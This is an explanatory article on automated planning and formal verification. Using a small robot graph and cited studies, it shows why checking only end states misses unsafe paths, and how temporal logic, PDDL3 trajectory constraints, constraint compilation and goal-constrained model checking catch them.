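# Safe End States and Unsafe Paths: How Verification Checks What a Planner Passes Through

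## What is the difference between a safe end state and a safe path?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, a list of possible actions with their effects, and a goal, and returns a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions that should achieve the goal. Engineers use planners in logistics, search and rescue, and space missions. In the neighbouring field of formal verification, researchers try to prove mathematically that a system never misbehaves, whereas testing can check only some of its behaviours.

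People usually state goals by specifying where the system should finish, not what happens on the way. A robot told to reach a parking spot may cross a closed area to get there, and anyone who inspects only the parked robot will find nothing wrong.

A state describes everything the model represents about the system and its surroundings at one moment. An action moves the system from one state to another. A trajectory, or path, is the sequence of states that the system passes through or, for continuous motion, the curve. The goal set contains the states in which the task counts as done, and the unsafe set contains the states that must not occur. A specification is a formal statement of what trajectories must do or avoid. An end state is safe if it lies outside the unsafe set, and a path is safe if all its states do. A safe path therefore always has a safe end state, but an unsafe path can have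 one too.

### Two routes to the same place

A graph with seven states is enough to show the difference. The robot starts in s0, the only goal state is g, and the only unsafe state is u.

```
s0 → u → g
s0 → a → b → c → d → g
```

Here, u is the closed area, g is the parking spot, and a to d are the corridor around the closed area. The direct route takes two moves and the detour takes five. No move leads out of g. Both routes end in the same state, so no check of the end state can distinguish them.

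There are three questions to ask about this graph, and people often confuse them.

1. Does some path reach g through u? Yes: s0, u, g.
2. Does some path reach g without u? Yes: s0, a, b, c, d, g.
3. Does every path that the planner might return avoid u? That depends on the planner.

A planner that always returns the shortest plan will send the robot through u every time, and one that may return any plan that works will sometimes do so. Both search the same graph, which includes a safe route, so proving that a safe route exists doesn't show that the robot will take it. If the designer deletes u before the search begins, the planner will never send the robot through it.

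The opposite mistake is to treat any path into u as a fault in the planner's output. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) illustrates this with a microwave oven. A model checker, a program that searches a model's behaviours for one that breaks the specification, finds that starting the oven straight away leads to an error state. But that sequence never heats anything, so a planner with heating as its goal would discard it and return "close the door, start the oven", which is free of errors. Similarly, if we remove the move from u to g in the example graph, the robot can still enter u, but no plan for g passes through it.

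These are all questions about reachability. *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2019) defines the reachability problem as whether any behaviour of a system that starts in a given initial set can reach a given target state. The target may be a goal the system should reach or a hazard it should avoid. On a finite graph, checking whether some path from s0 reaches g through u involves two reachability problems, whether s0 can reach u and whether u can reach g. Checking whether some path reaches g without passing through u involves only one, whether s0 can still reach g after u is deleted from the graph. Checking whether the planner's own paths avoid u also requires a description of which paths the planner can return.

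### The same questions in temporal logic

Verifiers need specifications in a form that a machine can check, and the usual choice is temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. Three operators matter here: F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). Plans are finite, so the finite-trajectory version of the logic fits them best. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, give its definitions. The formula p U q is true of a trajectory if q holds at some position k and p holds at every position before k. F q is then shorthand for "true U q", and G p for "not F not-p". With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the example gives:

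| Formula | In words | s0, u, g | s0, a, b, c, d, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| F g | eventually the goal | true | true |
| G ¬u | never unsafe | false | true |
| ¬u U g | not unsafe until the goal | false | true |
| F(u ∧ F g) | unsafe first, goal later | true | false |

The direct route violates ¬u U g. Counting from zero, g occurs only at position 2, so ¬u must hold at positions 0 and 1, but the robot is in u at position 1. The detour satisfies the formula because g occurs at position 5 and the robot is not in u at any of the five positions before it.

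F g specifies only where the planner must finish, and both routes satisfy it. The nesting in F(u ∧ F g) fixes the order of events, whereas F u ∧ F g would also be true of a trajectory that reached the goal first and became unsafe afterwards.

G ¬u and ¬u U g give the same result on both routes, but they are different requirements. A robot that never leaves s0 satisfies G ¬u but violates ¬u U g, because it never reaches g. If the graph also had a move from g to u, a robot could take the detour to g and then enter the closed area. That trajectory satisfies ¬u U g but violates G ¬u, because "until" places no condition on what happens after arrival.

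Engineers call ¬u U g the reach-avoid property. Xue, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Reach-avoid Verification Based on Convex Optimization*, define it for continuous motion. From every initial state, the trajectory must be in the target set at some time T and in the safe set at every time from 0 through T. Their definition covers the moment of arrival, whereas the finite-trajectory "until" covers only the positions before it. If some state were both a goal and unsafe, the finite-trajectory formula would accept a robot that ended there. This difference has no effect in the example, where g and u are different states, but it could matter a good deal in a real specification.

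Chen, Tam and colleagues, in *Signal Temporal Logic meets Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, match temporal logic operators to reachability problems. "Eventually" corresponds to plain reachability, "always" to avoidance, and "until" to reaching one set while avoiding another.

A formula of this kind is true or false of a single trajectory, so whoever poses the question has to add "some path" or "every path". A safe route exists if *some* path satisfies ¬u U g, but the planner is safe only if *every* path it might return satisfies the formula. In the example graph, a safe route exists, but a planner that may return any path to g is not safe.

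### Safety and liveness

G ¬u and F g also differ in what it takes to refute them. G ¬u is a safety property, which states that something will not happen, and F g is a liveness property, which states that something must happen. The distinction goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), a paper about programs whose parts run at the same time.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized this in *Defining Liveness*. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states, and extend a run that stops by repeating its last state forever. A property P is a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite opening piece whose continuations are all outside P too. So a violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls such a piece a "bad prefix".

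The sequence s0, u is already a bad prefix for G ¬u. Even if the robot later parks correctly, it has been in the closed area, and no later state changes that. A verifier can therefore refute a safety property with a counterexample, a concrete trajectory that breaks the specification, and that trajectory can stop at the first unsafe state.

Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that every finite run can be extended to satisfy. F g is an example. If the robot stops at b, it has not reached the goal but still might, so no finite observation refutes F g. The run violates F g only if the robot stays at b forever.

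Reach-avoid combines safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that is neither pure safety nor pure liveness, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For ¬u U g, the safety part is that u does not occur before g, and the liveness part is that g eventually occurs. The direct route violates the safety part at its second state, while a robot that waits forever at b violates only the liveness part.

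A liveness property with a time limit becomes a safety property. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania give the example of a mission that must finish within ten minutes. On the graph, "reach g within four moves" has the bad prefix s0, a, b, c, d, which uses all four moves without reaching g, so the detour is the route that breaks this rule.

A system with a proven "safety property" does not necessarily have a safe path. Lamport later explained that safety generalised the older idea of partial correctness, which means that if a program stops, it stops only in a state that meets the stated condition. Partial correctness is a safety property in the full technical sense, but it concerns only end states. For example, "If the robot stops, it stops in g" is true of both complete routes, including the one through the closed area.

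A change to the model can make an end-state check sensitive to the path. *Abstract Framework for All-Path Reachability Analysis toward Safety and Liveness Verification* (2026) reduces the claim that no run ever meets an error state to a claim about where all finished runs lead. Since a run can pass through an error state that has a way out, such as u, and still finish well, the method adds a new dead-end state, "error", and a move into it from every error state. In the example, this creates the path s0, u, error, which does not finish in g. The claim "every finished run ends in g" was true before the change and is false after it, because a run can reach u.

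### Sound, complete and over-approximate

A verifier is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe system, and complete if it returns "safe" for every safe system. Planning researchers also call a planner sound if its plans achieve the goal, and a planner that returns s0, u, g can be sound in that sense. For a system with seven states, a verifier can list every reachable state, which makes it both sound and complete.

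This is not possible for vehicles and power grids. Du and colleagues note that the reachability problem is undecidable for general models of continuous motion, and for models that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. This means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Tools therefore check only a limited time ahead, allow some false alarms, or give only probabilistic guarantees.

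A verifier that allows false alarms usually computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. Suppose a designer removes the move from s0 to u, so that the robot can no longer enter the closed area. Suppose also that the verifier tracks groups of states to reduce computation. If it groups a with b and c with d, none of the groups it reaches contains u. Those groups contain every reachable state, which proves that the robot avoids u. If the verifier instead groups a with u, perhaps because they are neighbours on the floor plan, it finds that the robot may be in the group {a, u} after one move. It then raises an alarm, which is false because the robot cannot reach u.

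*Power System CBFs* (2026), a study of electricity networks, describes a certificate of this kind as "sound and one-sided". If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, the true states don't either. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive unless someone finds a real trajectory into the unsafe set. The computation must also cover every moment up to the time horizon, because a set computed only for the final moment checks only the end state.

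Reach-avoid verification uses the same computation but adds a condition. As Xue and colleagues point out, the over-approximation must miss the unsafe states and also lie inside the target set. Overlap with the target does not prove that the system reaches it, because the system may never enter the overlapping states.

False alarms matter quite a lot in practice when the sets are loose. Xue and colleagues describe how errors accumulate as a tool computes each set from the one before, until many true properties become impossible to verify, especially with large initial sets or long horizons. Loose sets can also multiply the work. In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) ran one three-car scenario with two methods for computing reachable states. The tighter method explored 7 combinations of driving modes and the looser one explored 49, because the larger sets triggered mode changes that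 the smaller sets did not.

Simulation has the opposite bias because it visits only some of the reachable states. A simulated run through u shows that the system is unsafe, but even a thousand runs along the detour can't rule out that another run would reach u.

A method that is sound on paper can also be implemented unsoundly. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) built a program that checks the output of reachability tools step by step, and applied it to 17 results from three tools. It accepted all 8 results from Ariadne and rejected all 9 from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejected result may still be correct, because the program checks only the argument for the computed set. But the rejections led Qian and Platzer to bugs in both tools, and on other problems they could use those bugs to produce supposed over-approximations that were unsound.

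## Why would a planner choose a path through an unsafe state?

A planner sends the robot through the closed area because nothing in its task forbids or penalises going there. In classical planning, where every action has one known result, a plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it starts and the last state satisfies the goal. Preconditions are the facts an action requires, such as an open door. They usually describe what the robot is able to do, not what it is allowed to do, so a valid plan can pass through any state that the actions can produce. Both routes on the example graph are therefore valid, and a planner that minimises the number of moves returns the direct one.

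*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) traces this kind of behaviour to underspecified objectives. In one example, a robot breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path to the robot's destination. The search is working correctly here. The person who sent the robot would presumably have accepted a longer route, but the goal didn't include keeping the vase intact.

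A designer who does anticipate the hazard can penalize visits to the unsafe state u, limit their average number, or forbid them. Only forbidding them keeps the robot out of u no matter how long the detour is.

### Penalties

Suppose the planner minimizes the number of moves plus a penalty p for entering u. The direct route then totals 2 + p and the detour totals 5, so the planner picks the unsafe route whenever p is below 3. That threshold is the difference in length between the routes, so it changes with the map. With a penalty of 5, the robot avoids u. If a locked door later lengthens the detour to 12 moves, the direct route still totals 7, and the robot goes through u even though the penalty is the same.

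Many planners maximise a discounted reward, multiplying it by a factor below 1 for every move of delay. Suppose the factor is 0.9, the last move earns a reward of 1, and entering u on the first move brings a penalty of p, which is not discounted because there is no delay. The direct route through u earns the reward one move after the first, so its total is 0.9 − p. The detour earns it four moves after the first, so its total is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The planner therefore chooses the route through u whenever p is below 0.2439.

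A penalty of 0.2 doesn't keep this robot out of the unsafe state, even though the reward is only 1. The threshold for keeping it out also depends on the discount factor. At 0.99 the threshold drops to about 0.03, because a three-move delay barely reduces the discounted reward. It is highest, at about 0.47, when the factor is near 0.63. A penalty of 0.5 would therefore be enough on this graph at any discount factor, but calculating that requires knowing the length of both routes.

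Planning languages support penalties directly. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for describing planning problems. Its third version, PDDL3, lets users mark a rule as a preference and give it a weight (Gerevini and Long, 2006, *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*). A plan that breaks a preference is still valid, but its score gets worse by the weight. The penalty doesn't depend on how badly the plan breaks the rule, so a robot that breaks the preference "always stay out of u" gets the same penalty however long it stays in u and however often it returns.

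Gerevini and Long also give a competition problem about buying goods at markets and storing them in a depot. Most of its rules about the path, such as having at most one truck at a market at a time, have weights of 1 to 3, while the goals have weights of 4 to 12. They explain that achieving the goals generally matters more in this problem than how the trucks achieve them. That weighting is reasonable for trucks at a market, but it would be a bad choice if a path rule kept trucks out of a closed area with people in it.

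Gerevini and Long point out that a weight large enough to always favor safe plans would have to exceed any possible saving in time or fuel, and that this amount might be impossible to determine. They suggest a bounded score instead, where lower is better. Each plan scores 1 − 1/t, where t is its total time, plus 1 if it breaks the rule. With one unit of time per move, the direct route scores (1 − 1/2) + 1 = 1.5 and the detour scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Even a detour of 1,000 moves scores only 0.999, so if a safe plan exists, it always beats an unsafe one.

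### Budgets on expected violations

Some designers set a limit on violations instead of a penalty. The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. The constrained version adds a limit on an expected quantity, such as the number of violations. The solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state, possibly at random.

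Suppose the expected number of visits to u is limited to 0.1 per run. If the policy takes the direct route with probability q, the expected number of visits is q and the expected number of moves is 2q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 3q. A higher q means fewer moves, so the best policy sets q to 0.1, the highest value the limit allows, and averages 4.7 moves.

This policy meets its specification exactly, but it sends the robot through the closed area in 10% of runs, or about 100 times in 1,000 runs. The robot saves 0.3 moves per run on average compared with always taking the detour. Each crossing saves three moves, which is why the penalty threshold was also 3.

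An expected-cost budget makes sense for harms that add up, such as wear on a floor or use of fuel. It is poorly suited to harms that must never occur even once, because it limits only the average over runs. A policy satisfies G ¬u only if none of its runs enters u. A budget of zero visits to u has nearly the same effect, because the number of visits can't be negative and therefore averages zero only if the robot has zero probability of entering u.

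### Constraints on the whole trajectory

Before PDDL3, a PDDL goal was a condition on the last state. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, changed the definition of a valid plan so that the whole trajectory must satisfy the goal. Older problem files keep their meaning because PDDL3 treats a plain condition as one that must hold "at end". Designers can also put constraints in the domain description, next to the actions, which suits safety rules and legal requirements that apply to every task.

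Five of the constraints involve no clock times. The table gives their meaning for a trajectory s₀, …, sₙ, where φ and ψ are conditions on a single state.

| Constraint | True of the trajectory if and only if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds in sᵢ for every i from 0 to n | A fragile block never has anything on top of it |
| sometime φ | φ holds in sᵢ for at least one i from 0 to n | At some point, all the blocks are on the table together |
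| at-most-once φ | whenever φ holds in sᵢ, there is a j ≥ i such that φ holds from sᵢ through sⱼ and in no state after sⱼ | A truck visits a market at most once |
| sometime-before φ ψ | whenever φ holds in sᵢ, ψ holds in some sⱼ with j < i | A depot stores one kind of goods only after it has stored the full order of another |
| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ holds in sᵢ, ψ holds in some sⱼ with i ≤ j ≤ n | Whenever a truck loads fish, it later reaches a cold store |

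Some of the definitions are easy to misread. In sometime-before, the condition that must hold first is written second. It must hold in an earlier state, whereas sometime-after allows both conditions to hold in the same state. At-most-once allows a condition to hold during only one unbroken run of states, so a truck may stay at a market for ten states but may not leave and come back.

For the parking robot, the designer keeps the goal g and adds the constraint `(always (not (at u)))`. This rules out the direct route, so the shortest valid plan is the detour. PDDL3 has no "until" operator, but any plan that satisfies both the goal and the constraint also satisfies the reach-avoid property ¬u U g. Verifiers can instead require "sometime u" to search for unsafe plans. Researchers have also given PDDL3 constraints to language models.

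Marzal, Babli and colleagues (2017) show in *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* how a rule about the path can settle a choice that the goal leaves open. In their example, a truck has to swap two crates between distributors D1 and D3. The crates end up in the same places whichever distributor the truck visits first. But if the truck may visit D3 at most once, it has to visit D1 first, because otherwise it would have to return to D3 to deliver the crate from D1.

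### Compiling a constraint away

Most planners accept only classical problems, which have a goal for the last state and no constraints on the path. So researchers often compile the constraints away, which means translating the problem into a classical one that has a solution exactly when the original does. The translation adds facts to each state to record what has happened so far, so that a condition on the path becomes an ordinary condition on the current state.

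*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents a compiler of this kind called TCORE. Suppose the robot must pass a checkpoint b before parking, which is written as the constraint "sometime-before g b". TCORE would handle this constraint as follows.

1. It checks the initial state. If the robot were already at g, it could not have passed b earlier, and the compiler would report that the problem has no solution.
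2. It adds a new fact, seen-b, which starts out false because the robot starts at s0.
3. It adds an effect to the move from a to b, so that this move makes seen-b true.
4. It adds seen-b as a precondition to every move that ends in g, namely the moves from u and from d.
5. It drops the constraint and passes the new problem to an ordinary planner.

The planner can still move the robot from s0 to u, but it can't continue to g, because seen-b is false. On the detour, seen-b becomes true at the second move, so the last move is available. The compiled problem contains two versions of "the robot is at d", one with seen-b true and one with it false. The planner still looks only at the present state, but that state now includes the relevant part of the history.

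The other constraints need different bookkeeping:

- **always φ** needs no new fact. The compiler blocks any action that would make φ false.
- **at-most-once φ** uses a fact that records whether φ has ever held. The compiler blocks an action if φ held earlier, is false now, and would become true again.
- **sometime φ** uses a fact, hold, that becomes true once φ has held. The compiler adds hold to the goal.
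- **sometime-after φ ψ** also adds hold to the goal. An action that brings about φ without ψ makes hold false, and an action that brings about ψ makes it true again.

Bonassi and colleagues divide the constraints into two classes, which correspond closely to safety and liveness. The planner can discard a partial plan as soon as it violates an *always*, *at-most-once* or *sometime-before* constraint, but it can check *sometime* and *sometime-after* constraints only at the end of the plan.

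TCORE uses regression to block actions that would violate a constraint. Regression computes the condition that must hold before an action for a given formula to hold after it. A fact holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it held already and the action doesn't make it false. The move from s0 to u always makes "the robot is in u" true. Under "always not u", the compiler therefore gives this move a precondition that is never true, so the planner can never use it.

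Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE on 416 problems from five domains, and it solved 311. The next best system, which translates constraints into automata, solved 235, and the best planner with built-in support for the constraints solved 228. TCORE did much worse in the market-purchasing domain, where it solved 22 of 98 problems and the automata method solved 58. On several of those problems, TCORE failed before compiling the constraints, because it first has to ground the problem, which means writing out a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects.

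### Compiling without grounding

Grounding takes a lot of computation when actions involve several objects. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an action that picks up a tower of two blocks. Grounding creates one copy of this action for every ordered pair of blocks, so 100 blocks produce 9,900 copies. The paper's two compilers are "lifted", meaning they keep variables in the actions instead of writing out the copies.

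The first, LiftedTCORE, applies regression to actions with variables. For example, after an action puts down some block b, block 1 is on the table if b is block 1 or if block 1 was already there. This one formula covers every block in the problem.

The second, the Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC), does not use regression. It adds the same preconditions and effects to every action, and these check the state the robot is already in, so the check comes one step late. On the example graph, LCC lets the robot enter u but then makes every further action unavailable. Since no move follows the last state of a plan, LCC adds a final action to check that state, and the detour becomes five moves plus this check.

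Mantenoglou and colleagues compared the methods on 280 tasks from the seven domains of the latest International Planning Competition. Half of the tasks had constraints about named objects, and half had constraints with "for all" or "there exists". They used the same planner, LAMA, to solve all the compiled tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes each. LTL-C in the table is an older lifted compiler that uses automata.

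| | LCC | LiftedTCORE | TCORE | LTL-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 280 | 246 | 238 | 245 | 158 |
| Tasks solved in the five domains that LTL-C supports, of 200 | 173 | 165 | 173 | 158 |
| Average number of actions after compilation | 8 | 7 | about 21,000 | not reported |
| Average compilation time in seconds | 0.003 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 4.5 to 6.0 | not reported |

The lifted compilers produce far smaller problems, but they don't lead to noticeably more solved tasks, because LAMA grounds whatever it receives and so recreates the copies. Mantenoglou and colleagues expect the benefit to grow as planners that work without grounding improve. The gap with LTL-C is also smaller than the totals indicate, because 80 of the 280 tasks were in two domains where LTL-C could not run.

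LCC's late check can waste a lot of search. In one domain, the planner expanded about 408,000 states on average with LCC and 224 with LiftedTCORE, although in another it expanded fewer with LCC. Planning was more efficient with LiftedTCORE on 161 of the 234 tasks that both methods solved.

The two lifted methods, LCC and LiftedTCORE, do badly when there are many constraints. On an older benchmark where some problems have hundreds of constraints, TCORE solved 227 tasks, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39, though the lifted methods could not run in one of the four domains. A lifted compiler has to add a condition to an action if a constraint affects any copy of that action, so actions end up with many conditions. TCORE changes only the few copies that the constraint affects.

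### What a hard constraint costs

When a planner must avoid unsafe states, the first drawback users notice is a longer plan. Mantenoglou and colleagues describe a puzzle in which a robot, once pushed, slides until it hits a wall or another robot. The shortest plan takes two pushes, and the first leaves the robot on the square just below its goal. If a rule forbids that square, the shortest plan takes four pushes, one of which moves a second robot into place as a stop.

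Avoiding unsafe states can also take more computation, and how much more depends heavily on how the planner handles the rule. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues studied rules of the form "never φ". The simplest compilation adds "not φ" to the precondition of every action and to the goal. With it, their planner solved 43 of 573 tasks. When they left the problem unchanged and had the search discard any state where φ held, the planner solved 271. Both methods accept the same plans, but the compilation solved fewer tasks because φ is often a long formula, and the planner's preprocessing has to rewrite its negation for every action, which can make it exponentially longer.

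A constraint can also leave no valid plan. If someone blocks the corridor between c and d, the only way to g is through u. The planner then reports that the task has no solution if u is banned, but if u only carries a penalty of 1,000, it returns the direct route, which totals 1,002 including the penalty. This is probably the best reason to use a hard constraint for real hazards, because a person then has to decide whether to lift the ban. But a ban can be too strict. If the robot starts inside u, "always not u" is false from the first state, so even a plan that drives straight out is invalid. A rule with a time limit could allow that exit.

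Experiments by Steinmetz and colleagues show that a single added restriction can make a task unsolvable. For several delivery domains, they found a plan, banned a random combination of two or three road segments that it used, and repeated this until no plan was left. Removing the last ban made the task solvable again.

Proving that no safe plan exists is harder than finding one, since the search may have to explore every safe state. Steinmetz and colleagues speed this up by looking for traps, which they define as sets of states from which the system can't reach the goal without making φ true. With the corridor blocked after c, the states s0, a, b and c form a trap, because the only move out leads into u. A planner that detects this trap can stop at s0 without exploring the corridor. On 290 unsolvable tasks, discarding unsafe states proved 83 unsolvable, and the best trap method raised this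 to 139. More than half were still undecided after 30 minutes, so when a planner returns no plan under a hard constraint, it often hasn't proved the task impossible.

The benchmarks for the PDDL3 compilers don't test this. Bonassi and colleagues took their constraints from plans that already satisfied them, and Mantenoglou and colleagues kept only tasks with a solution. They also found it harder to generate "always" and "at-most-once" constraints that lengthened the plan without making the task unsolvable. Only 41 of the 280 constraints in their dataset are "always" constraints, the type that keeps a robot out of a closed area, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance on other types.

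## How can every plan for a given goal be checked?

If a designer bans the unsafe state u, the planner can't return a plan that passes through it. Shrinah and Eder recommend such bans, but they point out that a ban hides errors in the planning model. An undetected error can then rule out plans that should have been valid. Many models have no ban, because nobody foresaw the hazard or the designer expected the actions' preconditions to exclude it. In all these cases, someone still has to check whether the model allows unsafe plans.

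### Checking one plan

A plan validator is a program that checks whether a candidate plan solves a planning problem. Most planning competitions use one called VAL. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), VAL runs the plan one action at a time and checks each action's preconditions. If every action can be executed, VAL compares the last state with the goal.

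A check of this kind accepts the route s0, u, g, though the validator's labels can obscure this. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which describes a monitor for robot task plans, uses a validator with three verdicts: unsafe, safe but short of the goal, and valid. "Unsafe" can mean that a plan breaks an explicit safety rule, but in the standard benchmarks it mostly means that an action's preconditions did not hold. A plan can therefore pass even when nobody has told the validator which states are dangerous.

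In temporal planning, where actions take time, validators also check invariants, which are conditions that must hold for as long as an action runs. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, give the example of an elevator whose door must stay closed throughout the move. Their validator lists every moment when an action starts or ends, and between each consecutive pair of moments it checks the invariants of all actions running then. One check per gap is enough because the model's state changes only at the listed moments.

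A validator makes a plan more trustworthy mainly because it is simpler than the planner and so easier to inspect. Abdulaziz and Koller argue that the rules for temporal plans are complicated enough to undermine this advantage. They therefore proved their validator correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### Searching the whole model

A validator needs a plan to work on. To cover plans that no planner has produced yet, verifiers use a model checker. An explicit-state model checker, which handles states one at a time, works roughly like this:

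1. It records the initial state.
2. It applies each available action to a recorded state and computes the next state.
3. If the new state violates the property, it stops and prints the path that led there.
4. If the state is new and violates nothing, it records the state and later continues from it.
5. If no states are left to explore, the property holds.

For the property "never in u", the search on the example graph ends after one move and prints s0, u.

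In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues applied this to Aspen, a planner that commanded NASA's Earth Observer 1 satellite. They built a translator from Aspen's models to the input language of the model checker Spin. Each activity becomes a small process that waits until its preconditions hold and then changes the state. To get a plan, they had Spin try to prove that no run reaches the goal. If the proof fails, the counterexample Spin returns is a plan.

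Havelund and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a planetary rover that drills, uplinks its data to a spacecraft and recharges. Spin first returned a run in which the rover did the uplink before drilling, because the model did not require a full data buffer. When they added that requirement, Spin found no run with an uplink, because the rover had too little power. It started with 75 units and could gain 25, drilling took 70 and the uplink took 30, and the model didn't allow the power to fall below 10. They raised the starting power to 85 and the capacity to 110, and Spin then returned a sensible plan. Finally, they searched for a run in which the uplink came before any drilling and found none.

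The power shortage shows why the verifier should first confirm that the goal is achievable. If a model has no plans, a search for unsafe plans finds nothing.

The satellite's own model had about 7,300 lines and well over 100 activities. Its designers worried that two instruments might access the onboard recorder at the same time. Spin explored 2.5 billion states in eight hours on eight processors without finding such a case. This does not prove that none exists, because Havelund and colleagues used a memory-saving mode that can skip states. They estimated that a person can read about a hundred plans, so the search still covered far more than manual review could.

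### Violations that no plan contains

Planning models allow many runs that never achieve a meaningful goal. Havelund and colleagues therefore warn that a claim about all runs must be limited to those that do. Shrinah and Eder developed a method based on this warning.

Shrinah and Eder take one example from *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (2005), in which Smith, Holzmann and colleagues used Spin to check planning models for NASA missions. The planner had to schedule five data-producing activities, with a buffer that could hold four blocks of data and two activities that could empty it. Spin returned a sequence in which both emptying activities came first, when the buffer was already empty. The buffer was then full after four data-producing activities, and the fifth never ran. Shrinah and Eder object that scheduling all five was the planner's goal, so a sound planner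 would have discarded this sequence.

In the simpler case of the microwave oven described earlier, the safety property is G ¬Error, the goal is Heat, and the false alarm is the single action "start the oven", taken with the door open.

A designer who mistakes such a sequence for a fault may add restrictions to the model to remove it. Shrinah and Eder worry that these restrictions can block behaviour the planner needs, or introduce real faults. False alarms can also distract engineers from the counterexamples that matter.

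### Goal-constrained verification

Shrinah and Eder start from a planning problem (D, s₀, g), where D is the domain model, s₀ the initial state and g the goal. They call a plan redundant if some of its actions can be deleted and the rest still achieve g. A *valid planning counterexample* for a safety property is a non-redundant plan that reaches g but violates the property. On the example graph, s0, u, g meets this definition, since the robot needs both moves.

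The verifier searches for such plans in three steps, where p is the condition that should hold in every state, such as "not in u".

1. Ask the model checker to prove ¬F g on the model M. The proof should fail, which shows that a plan exists.
2. Add the guard ¬g to every transition in M. In the resulting model, M′, nothing can move once the goal holds.
3. Ask the model checker to prove p′ = ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g) on M′.

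The formula p′ states that no run both breaks the rule and reaches the goal, in either order. The guard ends a run of M′ if it reaches g, so any violation in that run must come before or at the moment of arrival. The method therefore also catches a goal state that is itself unsafe.

The nested formula F(¬p ∧ F g) would enforce the order without a guard, but slightly less well, because it would still count a run that reached the goal, left it through u and came back.

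The proof that the method works covers both possible outcomes. If the model checker returns a counterexample, that run contains a state where p fails and a state where g holds, and the guard ensures that the failure doesn't come after the goal. The run is also possible in the original model M, because the guard only removes transitions. So M allows an unsafe way to the goal.

Now suppose the model checker finishes without a counterexample. Every run of M′ then satisfies p′, which can be rewritten step by step:

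```
¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)
≡ ¬F g ∨ ¬F ¬p
≡ ¬F g ∨ G p
≡ F g → G p
```

Every run of M′ that reaches the goal is therefore safe throughout. Every plan of M that stops at the goal is also such a run, because the guard blocks only moves out of goal states and the plan never makes one. All of these plans are therefore safe.

In the microwave model, "start the oven" satisfies F ¬p but not F g, so it is no longer a counterexample. On the example graph, Spin would still correctly report the path s0, u, g.

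### Asking a planner for an unsafe plan

A planner can also do this check. Shrinah and Eder keep the original goal g, add the violation as a PDDL3 trajectory constraint ("at some point, not p"), and compile the constraint away. Any plan the planner then finds reaches g but violates p. If no such plan exists, every plan that achieves g satisfies p. Albarghouthi and colleagues had already used planners as verifiers, but they made the violation itself the goal, so the planner could return sequences that violate p without ever reaching g.

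The same reasoning answers other questions about all plans. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a tool that explains to users why a plan lacks some property they want. In one example, two trucks with three units of fuel each deliver packages. No plan can carry packages 0 and 2 in the same truck and also keep the red truck off the road between the café and the packing station, so every plan that puts those packages in one truck sends the red truck down that road. The tool proves this by showing that the combined goal has no solution, which is also how the planner method shows that every plan for g avoids u.

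A planner's verdict of "safe" is only as reliable as its search. Aspen, for instance, uses rules of thumb to explore a small part of the possible plans. Havelund and colleagues note that if it returns no plan, one may still exist. Shrinah and Eder therefore used the planner MIPS-XXL with breadth-first search, which examines all shorter action sequences before longer ones and, on a finite model, eventually covers every reachable state. If the search times out before finding a plan, it remains unknown whether one exists.

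### The cave diver

Shrinah and Eder tried both methods on a problem from the 2014 International Planning Competition. A diver enters an underwater cave at the entrance, L0, to photograph other locations. The diver can hold up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for every swim and every photo. The diver must decompress before surfacing and can do so only at the entrance. The safety rule is that the diver must not drown, which here means being underwater, away from the entrance, with no full tank in hand or at the diver's location.

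They simplified the problem to one diver and let the diver go back into the water after a dive. The goal was to have the diver out of the water and a photo of location L1 taken. They ran four checks.

| Run | Tools | What a counterexample had to include | Counterexample returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spin and MIPS-XXL | Drowning | Prepare one tank, enter the water, swim to L1 |
| 2 | Spin and MIPS-XXL | Drowning and a photo of L1 | Prepare two tanks, enter the water, swim to L1, take the photo |
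| 3 | Spin, without the guard | Drowning and the full goal | Prepare four tanks, enter the water, swim to L1, take the photo, swim back, decompress, enter the water again, swim to L1 |
| 4 | Spin with the guard, and MIPS-XXL | Drowning and the full goal | None, after an exhaustive search by both tools |

In each of the first three runs, the diver uses the last tank on the last action. In run 3, the diver has already surfaced with the photo, then uses the fourth tank on a pointless second dive. A planner that stops at the goal would never schedule that dive, and the guard removes it.

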